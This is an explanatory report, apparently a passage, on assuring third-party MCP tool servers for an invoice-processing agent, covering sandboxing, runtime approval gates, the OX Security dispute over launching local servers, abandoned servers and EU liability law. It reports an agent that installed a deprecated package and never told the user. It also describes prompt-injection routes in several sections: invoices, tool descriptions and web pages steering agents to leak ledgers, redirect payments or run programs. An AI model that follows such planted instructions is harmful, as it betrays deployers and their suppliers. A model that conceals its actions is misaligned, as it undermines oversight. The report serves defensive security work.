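| Text in an invoice tells the agent to email the ledger to an attacker | No effect | Stops it | Stops it, unless the attacker is an approved recipient |
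| The email package adds a hidden recipient | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| The converter changes an account number | No effect | Stops it only if a policy checks the number against another source | No effect |
| A tool description tells the agent to redirect payments | No effect | Same as above, if the planner reads the publisher's text | No effect |

False results are the hardest to contain. No sandbox stops the converter from returning a wrong account number, and Foerster and colleagues show that false results can also determine which steps of a plan the agent follows. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, with no added instruction, and the agent clicked it because the plan included a branch for closing cookie notices. If the firm's plan has one branch for known suppliers and another for new ones, a malicious converter can control which branch runs by changing a supplier's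 name.

A server may also misuse data it needs for its job. Tallam and Miller point out that if a sandbox permits email, a misled agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The accounting service, which has to store the ledger, could likewise disclose it.

That service is also remote, so AgentBound has nothing to put in a container. CaMeL is more useful here because it controls what the agent sends. The firm could label each field with the recipients who may read it, so that the publisher receives only the ledger and the payments. Small leaks may remain. In an example from Tallam and Miller, the number of times a plan repeats a harmless request equals a secret number, so whoever runs the server can learn the secret by counting requests.

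Finally, the deployer has to trust the container or interpreter in place of the server. According to Bühler and colleagues, AgentBound relies on Docker, the isolation features of the Linux kernel, and the software that runs Python and JavaScript programs. An attacker who found a flaw in Docker could escape the container. CaMeL relies on its interpreter, its labels and a correct policy for every tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

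This is usually a good exchange. Docker has many users, a public record of its flaws and a known maintainer, so the evidence for it is far better than for a converter from an unknown account. But all the firm's local servers would depend on the same boundary, so a single flaw in Docker would undermine the claims about all of them at once.

### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Containment restricts what a server can do, but it doesn't determine when the agent may keep using it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules for deciding during a task whether the available evidence still permits the next action. Three of these rules apply directly to third-party tools.

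A component is either eligible for a given task or not, which can depend on its version, its tested abilities and the type of data. The invoice firm might make version 1.2 of its converter eligible for printed invoices but not for handwritten ones. The system rechecks eligibility before each use.

A person's approval covers the exact versions of the component, rules, context, input and output that they reviewed, and it lapses if any of these changes before the action takes place. For example, if the manager approves a payment and the converter then updates itself and returns a different account number, the manager has to review the payment again.

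*Unknown evidence counts as failure.* The contract has a list of mandatory checks, called gates. Each returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or ⊥ if nobody knows. The agent may act only if

(next step = act) ∧ (g₁ = 1) ∧ (g₂ = 1) ∧ … ∧ (gₙ = 1)

where g₁ to gₙ are the gates that apply. A missing result blocks the action just as a bad one does, and the system has to retry, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop. If a required reviewer isn't available in time, it must wait or stop, and may never approve by default.

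These rules turn parts of an assurance argument into conditions that a program can check. They work well for the converter because the firm can hash the converter's files and treat any change as a new version. The accounting service is a poor fit because an unannounced change would leave old approvals in force, and marking its version as unknown would make the gate block every payment.

Strict gates have drawbacks even when they work. Zabolotnii warns that a system that stops whenever it is unsure can cause harm through delays and refused service. For the invoice firm, that would mean paying suppliers late.

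### Gates compared with a score

Many products instead add up weighted risk signals and refuse an action when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii cites an example from one vendor's documentation with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. No single signal can reach 0.6, so the system allows an action even if the most serious detector alone reports a problem with full confidence.

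Zabolotnii compared the two methods on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half contained a fault. The score with the vendor's settings let through 56 of the 63 faults that called for an outright block and all 24 that called for human review. The gates at first let through 7 of the 87, all of them review cases. He then changed one of the detectors in response and reran the test, and the gates let through none. The second result is weak evidence of how the gates would perform on new cases, because he had improved the detector using the same set.

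With better settings, the score matched the gates on every case. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no detectors, the two methods always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. One alarm is then enough to refuse the action, whatever the other detectors report. A firm that already has a scoring product may be able to get the same effect by lowering its threshold.

In a smaller test of approvals, Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events and the correct response to each. The full contract got all 18 right, while a version that kept accepting old approvals and checks after something had changed got 13 right. Because he wrote both the rules and the answers, the test shows that the rules work as he intended but doesn't establish that they are the right rules.

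### The cases written blind

All of those cases came from the gates' author. For a fairer test, Zabolotnii had a model from another company write 124 new ones. The model had the policy and a public description of three gates, but not the code, the earlier cases or any results. The new set had 45 harmless changes and 79 faults, of which 53 should be blocked and 26 should go to human review.

The gates let through 35 of the 79 faults, or 44%, and blocked one harmless change. The well-tuned score let through the same 35. Both methods use the same detectors, and no rule for combining their results can catch a fault that every detector misses.

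Zabolotnii then reviewed the 35 misses. He attributes 2 to errors in the test and 11 to dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose. Another 6 weakened a software test in a way this detector isn't meant to catch. Excluding these 19 leaves 16 misses out of 62, or 26%. Excluding the dummy passwords is reasonable, but excluding the 6 weakened tests is more debatable, because a deployer would want something to catch them. Counting them raises the rate to 22 out of 68, or 32%. Seven of the 16 were passwords in forms the detector didn't recognise, such as one split across several lines.

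Every case in the study was synthetic, and none involved a third-party tool server. In a final test on requests to merge code, a separately written program with the same abilities did exactly as well as the contract. The invoice firm can't use the study's rates to estimate how many bad tool calls such a system would miss.

The problem of the missing detector does apply to the firm. Suppose it had used the contract with `postmark-mcp`, with gates that required an approved version, an approved recipient in the call and a manager's approval. If the firm had first reviewed and approved version 1.0.16 without noticing the extra line, every email would have passed every gate. To stop the copies, the firm would have needed a gate that checked the recipients in the message Postmark received.

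## The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

A sandbox can limit a local server once it is running, but the host has to start the server first. In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about who should check what the host starts.

The host's settings list a program and its arguments for each local server. The official MCP software kits launch that program with the host's permissions, without checking that it is a tool server. If it isn't, the kit returns an error, but only after the program has run.

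OX Security, in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, calls this a critical flaw in MCP's architecture. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's researchers first saw the behaviour in GPT Researcher, a program that let users add their own servers. They suspected an adapter from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, but then traced the cause to the official kits.

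### How an attacker could use it

The behaviour gives an attacker nothing as long as only the deployer can write the entries. OX looked for products in which somebody else could, and found several:

- LangFlow lets people build agents in a web browser. OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet, and bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, reports that the page for adding servers did not require a login.
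- Letta AI and DocsGPT offered only remote servers in their forms, but the software behind the forms still accepted local ones. An attacker who altered the request could start a program on the machine that ran the service.
- The coding tool Windsurf let its agent edit the settings file without asking the user, so hidden instructions on a web page could add an entry. Most other coding tools ask first, according to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026).

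A marketplace listing could also supply a harmful entry, and most of the marketplaces OX tested accepted its submission.

OX's strongest result is that it ran commands on six live services. Its estimates of scale are weaker. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own gateway for agents, OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers through an internet search engine. The estimate of 200,000 is about 27 times that number, and OX's summary doesn't explain the difference.

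The figure of 150 million downloads is no better a guide to exposure. The same post lists 73 million for the Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, so a single installation may count twice.

### What the vendors replied

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and later approached other vendors whose products start local servers in the same way. The blog post quotes five replies:

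| Vendor or product | Reply, in summary |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | This is how local servers work, and the design is "a secure default" |
| LangChain | The application's author must check untrusted input |
| FastMCP | The specification calls for starting a program, so this is not a vulnerability |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Known issue, with no fix planned in the near term |
| Cursor | By design, since the user must accept any edit to the settings file |

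The post treats these responses as the same, but Google, unlike the others, accepts that there is an issue. CSO Online adds that AWS, NVIDIA and other makers either considered the behaviour intended or declined to change it because they relied on other controls, such as user approval or a container.

Anthropic also told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That is a good answer to the Windsurf route, where an agent edits a file on the user's own machine and a permission dialog could block the edit. It doesn't help with a web form, where the attacker is the user and would grant permission.

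Anthropic declined to change the protocol. It did update its security policy, which now advises developers to use adapters for local servers with caution.

### Should the kits check the command?

This feature is meant to start programs. A deployer's own server may be a script that isn't on any list of approved programs, so a kit that accepted only familiar names would block legitimate work. The host also has information that is unavailable to the kit, such as whether an entry came from an administrator's file or a stranger's form. A reader of Hackaday's *How Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol Allows For Easy Remote Execution* (2026) compared the kits to a web server, which an administrator could also configure to run a destructive program without anyone blaming the web's protocol. Another reader replied that web servers usually run with limited permissions, while many local tool servers do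 not.

OX's best argument is that a check in the kits would reach all of the tens of thousands of developers who build on them, whereas a warning in a policy reaches only those who read it. Its researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers".

There is some evidence that developers don't add the check themselves. OX found that few products filtered the entries at all. Upsonic and Flowise, two tools for building agents, did restrict which programs could run, but both allowed npx, the JavaScript launcher, which can run other programs through an ordinary option. In August 2026, OX's table of ten flaws in individual products listed three as patched, six as reported and one with only a warning. OX had already found a problem in each of these products, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all developers get the check wrong.

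OX proposed four changes:

1. The kits would start only servers described in a manifest, in place of any command.
2. The kits would block high-risk programs by default.
3. A developer who builds the command from changing input would first have to switch on a setting marked as dangerous.
4. Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

The second would help less than it seems to. The programs OX wanted to block include command shells and tools that download or delete files, but its examples don't include npx, which the Flowise bypass used. Even without that bypass, npx can download and run any public package, including one the attacker published, so restricting which launchers are permitted doesn't ensure that the packages they run are safe.

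The third proposal is more convincing. It would make developers notice the danger when they create it, without burdening the others. It is also consistent with Anthropic's argument, because the host would still decide which programs to run.

### What changed afterwards

The kits' behaviour does not appear to have changed. In August, OX still said the root cause had not been addressed at the protocol level. The Model Context Protocol security policy, as it stood in July, explains that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the kits don't defend the host against it. A deployer that runs local servers with reduced permissions has to enforce those limits itself.

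The project does accept some duties. It treats injection flaws and other programming mistakes in its official software development kits as vulnerabilities, and when someone reports one, the maintainers check whether the kits for other languages share it. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's security interest group covers process isolation for local servers and helps people who have reported a flaw reach the right maintainer.

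*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), which predates the dispute and is now final, requires any host with one-click installation to show the exact command in full, with a warning, and to wait for the user's approval. This requirement would not have protected LangFlow, where the attacker fills in the form. Delimarsky also concedes that users may approve a malicious command anyway.

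SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by the network and security company Akamai, which found that the July revision of the protocol removes several older risks but leaves more for developers and platform operators to secure. For example, the headers of a request may not match its body, so a gateway that checks only the headers could approve one action while the server performs another. Drawing on experience of building agent systems, Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, also concludes that enforcement has moved from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

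The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an outside assessment published in May, describes MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It recommends both clearer specifications and careful coding, so it doesn't place the whole burden on either side.

### "Inputs are checked upstream"

A deployer that buys a host might claim in its assurance argument that the software's supplier checks inputs. The replies to OX show how this claim can fail. The kit's maintainers assume that the framework or the host has checked the entry, while LangChain assumes that the application's author has. The application's author may assume that the kit blocks anything dangerous. In contract terms, the attacker's program runs even though every component keeps its guarantee, because each guarantee depends on an assumption that another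 component has broken.

If the kits stay as they are, the deployer needs evidence about its own host. The invoice firm should first find out who can add or change an entry. If only an administrator can edit the settings file, and the agent can't write to it, the behaviour OX describes adds little risk, because the firm chose the email package and the converter and already has to justify running them. But if the host is a web platform where any employee can add a server, any employee, or anyone with a stolen login, can run a program with the platform's permissions.

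The firm can test this with a program that only creates an empty file. It should try to add the program through each form, an imported configuration, and a document containing instructions for the agent to add it. It should also try altering a request to specify a local server, even if the form offers only remote ones. If the file appears without an administrator's approval, the check is missing, even if the screen shows an error message.

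If the maintainers adopted OX's proposals, the firm could cite a check in the kit, but it would still have to show that its host uses a version with the check and hasn't switched it off. It would also need evidence about the package itself, since a correctly formed entry can start a server like `postmark-mcp`.

### Servers that nobody maintains

Anthropic and OX disagree about the kits, but some widely used servers no longer have anyone to fix them. In November 2026, Glow Labs, the research group of a security company, described coding agents that installed reference servers from an archived repository. Help Net Security reports that in one session, an agent that had to set up a GitHub server chose the abandoned one instead of the MCP server that GitHub maintains.

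Glow studied transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have supplied the package name from its model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. This suggests that the mistake usually starts with the model, but it doesn't measure how often agents make the mistake. Glow saw the same pattern in several products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

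The abandoned packages had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025. Agents may account for only some of these downloads, because old settings files also still trigger them.

Glow found four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Hidden instructions on a page can make the agent start another program instead of the browser, and the host allows it because the user has approved browsing. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaw. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025.

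The maintainers had warned that the code comes with no security guarantees, and Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*, a directory page for one of the archived servers, reproduces that warning. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes even the current reference servers as educational examples and excludes their repository from vulnerability reports. The maintainers have sometimes fixed flaws anyway, as they did for the Git server in December 2025, but a deployer can't count on that. An agent that recalls a package name from training may never open the page with the warning.

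### Who could act

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, lists four parties who could reduce the problem:

| Party | What it could do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of hosts | Refuse abandoned servers or warn about them, including those already installed | Protects everyone only if every maker does it |
| Makers of models | Update what the models know | Expensive, so Cohen considers it unlikely |
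| Owners of the packages | Fix the flaws | The maintainers have said that no fix will come from the archived repository |
| Security companies | Check each installation before the agent carries it out | Protects only deployers who add the check |

Cohen says the last option works today. This is true of hosts that allow such checks, but he works for a company in that business. He thinks only a fix by the owners would protect people who keep using the servers.

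The packages are hard to withdraw. An owner can take a package off npm only if it has no other owners, no other public package depends on it, and it has fewer than 300 weekly downloads. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. npm itself removes malware, but Cohen found no case in which it had removed a package for being vulnerable.

A deprecation warning may not prevent installation either. The maintainers said they would consider marking the Puppeteer package as deprecated, but npx still installs deprecated packages. In one session, an agent read that a package was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user.

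Cohen's list leaves out the deployer, which can act without waiting for any of those listed. Glow advises security teams to search their settings for the old packages, switch to the service owner's server where there is one, and approve a single server for each service.

### A name for each duty

For every third-party server, the assurance argument should record who will check, patch, warn and withdraw. The invoice firm's entry for its email package might look like this:

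| Duty | What somebody has to do | Whom the firm might name |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Make sure that only an approved program can start | The host's developer, if its documents promise this and the firm's test confirms it |
| Patch | Fix flaws and release a new version | The publisher, if it has a published policy for security reports |
| Warn | Tell the firm about a flaw or the end of support | An employee who reads the publisher's notices and the vulnerability databases |
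| Withdraw | Remove the server from every machine | An administrator with the authority to stop invoice processing |

A party belongs in the last column only if it has accepted the duty in a contract or published policy. Otherwise the firm has to name one of its own staff or record that it accepts the risk. The obvious party may also be the wrong one to name. News reports said Anthropic had refused to change MCP, but according to Tom's Hardware, the company had already donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation by then.

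The NSA recommends an inventory of all MCP agents and tools with their versions, patch history and known security concerns. The names could go in this inventory too. Each name needs a date, because a publisher that fixes flaws this year may archive its server next year. The inventory also has to include servers that agents installed on their own. According to Glow, ordinary software inventories miss these because the launcher never registers them as applications.

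The file converter will probably have a gap under "patch", since the firm knows its publisher only by an account name. If the firm has a programmer, it could maintain its own copy. If not, it could set a deadline in advance, such as requiring the administrator to remove the converter within two days of learning about a serious flaw, and keep a way to enter invoices by hand until it finds a replacement.

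## Who answers in law for a third-party tool

The invoice firm can assign each duty in its inventory to a named party, but a court or regulator will divide the duties according to the law. Medical device makers have used bought-in software for decades, and their US regulator leaves almost all responsibility with the company that chose the software.

### The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software

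The US Food and Drug Administration's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), first issued in 1999, covers generally available software, such as an operating system, whose life cycle the device maker does not fully control. The maker gives up that control but "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. The guidance is not binding, and a maker can meet the underlying regulations in another way.

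Some of the paperwork resembles the SOUP records for IEC 62304. The guidance adds more specific advice about changes:

- When the device starts, it should ideally check the title, version and configuration of all its software. If something is wrong, it should warn the operator and shut down to a safe state.
- If customers may run the device with several versions of a component, the maker should validate the device with each one.
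- After a component changes, the maker should retest the whole system, because nobody outside the supplier knows which internal paths have changed.
- The maker should plan for the supplier to end its support. A component on sale today may be gone in two years.

If a software fault could lead to a probable risk of death or serious injury, the maker should also show that the supplier's development methods were good enough for this use. If it can't, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software may not be appropriate for the device. A supplier that wants to keep its methods secret from customers can file the details directly with FDA. The invoice firm's accounting publisher might similarly agree to disclose its methods to an independent auditor.

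The firm could program its host to make the start-up check on its two local servers.

### The deployer's role in four EU laws

Of the four EU laws that matter most here, only the AI Act uses the word "deployer", which there means someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The same firm can have a different role in each law:

| Law | Invoice firm | Publisher of the email package | Application |
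|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Deployer, and arguably also provider, since it assembled the agent | Third-party supplier, which matters only for high-risk systems | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | User; manufacturer if it markets the agent to others | Manufacturer, if it supplies the package commercially | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
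| Product Liability Directive | Possibly manufacturer of its own agent | Manufacturer, if it supplies the package commercially | Products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Controller | No role, unless it receives personal data | Since 25 May 2018 |

### AI Act: a written agreement with suppliers

The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the AI Act's supply-chain rules as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any third party whose tools, services or components the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Both parties have this duty, so a supplier can't simply refuse to discuss an agreement.

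CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a policy report, reads this as covering any third party that supplies such an input, unless the input is free and open-source. The Omnibus also added AI models to the list of inputs. They are missing from the older text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

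Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list, so Article 25(4) requires nothing of the invoice firm or its publishers. That would change if the firm's personnel department used the same agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The firm would then need an agreement with the accounting publisher if the agent still used the publisher's service.

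If the firm had bought the agent, the original provider would have to help it, for example by describing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious vendor will probably say so in its terms.

The exception for open source covers third-party tools, services and components made available to the public under a free and open-source licence, other than general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, lawmakers wanted to encourage these developers to document their work without requiring them to. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law.) The provider's own duties stay the same, so a provider that uses an open-source converter would itself have to produce evidence that it could demand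 from a commercial supplier.

Several points are unsettled. If a publisher releases its server's code under an open licence but also runs the server for paying customers, the exception covers the code but may not cover the running service. The article also leaves unclear whether standard terms on a website count as the written agreement. Those terms would need to describe real help, whereas a directory's disclaimer denies responsibility. If an agent finds a new server during a task, nobody will have signed an agreement before the first call.

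The AI Office, part of the Commission, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. A deployer outside the high-risk rules could use them too, and could also ask for notice of every change to a remote server. Such notice would help its assurance argument more than a general promise of security.

### Cyber Resilience Act: diligence and reporting

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold or supplied commercially in the EU. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

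Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build third-party components into a product, including open-source components that are not supplied commercially. Recital 34 suggests checking a component for a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that the product conforms), reviewing its history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases, or running extra security tests. How much due diligence is needed depends on the risk.

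Only the last of these would have had much chance of exposing `postmark-mcp` on the day it turned malicious, because its update history looked ordinary and nobody had reported it yet.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains the component, fix the vulnerability in its own product, and share any fix it has written (Article 13(6)). It must also handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, components included, for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter (Article 13(8)). A commercial publisher therefore couldn't archive a server and stop fixing it after a year if users could reasonably expect to use it for longer.

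The invoice firm runs its agent internally and doesn't market it, so it has no duty of diligence under this law. The maker of its host does, but recital 34 refers to components that a manufacturer integrates during design and development, and the firm added the converter later. On that reading, nobody has a legal duty under Article 13(5) to examine the converter before it handles invoices. If the firm began selling its agent to other companies with the converter inside, it would have that duty.

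Article 14 requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents that affect the product. Reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
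| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it fails to do so in time, the response team may tell them.

It's unclear whether a line of code that secretly copies email counts as a vulnerability, since the Act defines one as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and here the publisher created the threat. The definition of a severe incident fits better because it includes running malicious code on a user's systems. But a publisher who steals email is unlikely to report it. The reporting duty is more useful when an attacker has taken over an honest publisher's package, or when a host's maker discovers that a server it bundled is malicious.

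#### Open-source projects

The manufacturer's duties apply to open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially. Charging for the software is one sign of commercial supply. Recital 15 gives others, such as using the software to sell other services, or requiring users to hand over personal data for reasons other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Neither regular releases nor financial support from companies that use the software makes a project commercial.

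The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards" and exempts them from fines. Stewards are organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. The Agentic AI Foundation might qualify as the steward of MCP's software kits.

A package registry does not become a distributor merely by hosting software (recital 20), so npm would not have taken on a distributor's duties just because phanpak uploaded a package to it.

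#### Remote servers

The Act covers "remote data processing" only if the product's manufacturer designed the remote software, or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that software. If the email publisher sells a local package that works only with the publisher's own cloud service, the Act covers both the package and the service.

The accounting service, by contrast, probably falls outside the Act, because the firm installs nothing from the service's publisher and the publisher did not make the host. A separate cybersecurity law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, applies to cloud providers that are at least medium-sized, so many small publishers of remote servers may have no security duties under either law.

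### Product Liability Directive: who can claim, and for what

In the European Union, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this rule to software. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

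The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A remote tool server can therefore be a product under the directive even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover it. However, information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A skill that consists only of written instructions is hard to classify because it reads like a document, but an agent carries it out much as a computer carries out a program.

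#### Components and updates

If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim from the manufacturers of both the product and the component (Article 8), provided the component was within the product manufacturer's control. Control includes consenting to someone else's component. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component.

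A host that can connect to any MCP server only makes the connection possible, so its maker should not be liable for every server that users add. Recital 50 describes the opposite case, in which a television is sold as including a video application that the buyer has to download from another company, and the television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the application. A host with a built-in directory and one-click installation falls between these examples. Courts will probably look at whether the maker presented the server as part of its product.

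Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update within their control, or from their failure to supply updates needed for safety. A commercial publisher that released 15 clean versions and then a harmful one couldn't use the first 15 as a defence.

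Several other rules help the injured person:

- An outside attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product (Article 13), although the injured person's own negligence can, for example if they ignored a security update.
- Contract terms can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person (Article 15), so an "as is" licence is no defence against their claim.
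- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it refuses (Articles 9 and 10).

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Vendors told OX Security that the behaviour was by design, but that reply would not settle whether the product is defective.

A company that has paid compensation can normally try to recover the money from the component's manufacturer. If that manufacturer is a small software company, the two can agree in advance that it won't have to pay (Article 12). A firm that integrates a small publisher's server should check whether it has made such an agreement.

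#### The limits on claims

Only natural persons have a right to compensation. They can claim for death, personal injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property used only for work, or for any data used for work, even if the data also has a private use.

If an update to a commercial file server deletes a family's photographs from their home computer, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, unless they can restore them for free from a backup. If the same update deleted the invoice firm's ledger, the firm would get nothing under the directive, because it is a company and the ledger is business data.

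The directive doesn't cover leaks either. Recital 20 distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data, and under recital 24, privacy infringements and pure economic loss (money lost without injury or damage to property) don't create liability by themselves. A supplier who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after a leak might still argue that the illness was a personal injury, but would have to show that the defect caused it.

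### GDPR: when the tool's publisher is a processor

The GDPR covers leaks only of personal data. That includes a sole trader's name and bank account number, and the name of an employee on a company's invoice, but usually not a company's own account number.

The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data (Article 4). The invoice firm is the controller for the suppliers' data. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf, as the accounting service does when it stores the ledger and payments on the firm's instructions. If the service also used the data for its own purposes, such as building credit profiles to sell, it would become a controller for that use (Article 28(10)), even if its contract called it a processor.

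The publisher of a local server has no such role if it never receives any data. The firm runs the converter itself, as it runs its spreadsheet program. The firm still has to protect the data with appropriate security (Article 32), so it has a legal reason to examine the converter even though neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act gives it one.

Before the agent sends personal data to a remote server that acts as a processor, the firm has to do the following:

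1. Choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees of security and compliance (Article 28(1)).
2. Sign a contract that limits the processor to documented instructions and requires confidentiality, security, help with breaches, and deletion or return of the data at the end. It must also allow audits (Article 28(3)).
3. Find out which other companies the processor uses. It needs the firm's authorisation for them and must bind them to the same data protection duties (Article 28(2) and (4)).
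4. Check whether the data will leave the European Economic Area, which requires a further legal basis for the transfer (Chapter V).

An agent that picks a remote converter from a marketplace and sends it a sole trader's invoice will probably break these rules on the first call, even if the converter is accurate and not malicious. The firm can prevent this by restricting its host to an approved list of servers.

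It can be hard to tell whose processor a remote server's publisher is. If the firm added the server itself, the publisher is most likely the firm's processor. If the host is a cloud service and the vendor includes the server in that service, the publisher looks more like the vendor's subcontractor, and under Article 28(4) the vendor answers to the firm for the publisher's failures. The publisher of a connector that the vendor lists but the firm switches on could be either, so the contract should name the party responsible.

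### When the email package copies messages out

Suppose a small EU software company sells the firm a subscription to its email package. An update adds a hidden recipient, as in `postmark-mcp`, and 2,000 confirmations reach the publisher before the firm notices. The confirmations contain the names and account numbers of companies and sole traders.

The firm must first notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk (GDPR, Article 33). If the risk is high, as it may well be with stolen names and bank details, the firm must also tell the people concerned (Article 34). The publisher must file reports under the Cyber Resilience Act if the copying counts as a severe incident. It has also become an unlawful controller of the data it collected. The AI Act adds no duties, because the agent isn't high-risk.

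The losses fall unevenly:

| Loss | Who must compensate it under the four laws |
|---|---|
| A sole trader loses money to a fraudster who used the leaked details, or suffers distress | The publisher, and the firm too if it broke the GDPR, for example through poor security (Article 82) |
| A supplier company loses a customer because a competitor saw its prices | Nobody |
| The firm pays for an investigation and new passwords | Nobody |
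| The firm's payments stop for a week and suppliers charge late fees | Nobody |

"Nobody" means only that these four laws give no right to compensation. The supplier company might have a claim against the firm under a confidentiality clause, and the firm might have one against the publisher under the subscription contract or national law. Those claims depend on the wording of each contract and often on proof of fault.

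If the firm has broken the GDPR, it can avoid paying the sole trader only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Assurance records showing a dated review of the package, a test of each new version and a gateway that checked recipients would help the firm show that its security was appropriate. An assurance argument that merely assumed the package was trustworthy would help the sole trader's case. The law leaves open how much checking of a third-party tool is enough, since Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and doesn't mention version pins or scanners.

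#### An anonymous hobbyist

Now suppose the package is free and open-source, and the firm knows its publisher only by an account name. The AI Act would exempt the publisher even if the agent were high-risk. If the publisher made no money from the package, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive wouldn't apply to the publisher either.

The theft complicates this. Recital 14 of the directive treats free software as commercial if users supply personal data in exchange and the supplier uses the data for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A publisher who harvests email certainly uses it for something else, but "in exchange" suggests a bargain, and the firm never knew it was handing over data. The GDPR claim against the publisher also exists in theory, but a sole trader can't sue a publisher known only by an account name.

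The firm is then the only party anyone can find, so it may have to compensate the sole traders and will have no realistic way to recover the money. If it had built the package into a product for sale, it could also be liable to consumers for injuries or other covered damage, because recital 15 allows a claim against a manufacturer that integrates free software but not against the volunteer who wrote it.

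#### A hosted commercial service

If the email tool were a remote server run by an established company, the firm would have an identifiable processor under contract. The processor would have to tell the firm about a breach without undue delay. If it copied messages for its own use, it would be liable as a controller. Where the firm and the provider are both responsible for the same damage, a sole trader can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share (Article 82).

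Liability for the other three losses in the table would still depend on the contract, and a hosted service's standard terms may cap what it pays at a few months' fees. The firm should therefore check the cap as well as the security promises before it signs. The firm would have someone to pursue in law if the hosted service failed, though it can examine the hobbyist's package more fully beforehand.

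### Room for rulings

Some of these provisions don't apply yet, so there can be no judgments under them for now. The new product liability rules don't cover products placed on the market or put into service before 9 December 2026, and the duties to exercise diligence and have a written agreement start no earlier than December 2027. Until courts rule, the answers on one-click directories and text-only skills rest on the wording of the articles and on recitals, which guide courts but don't create duties.

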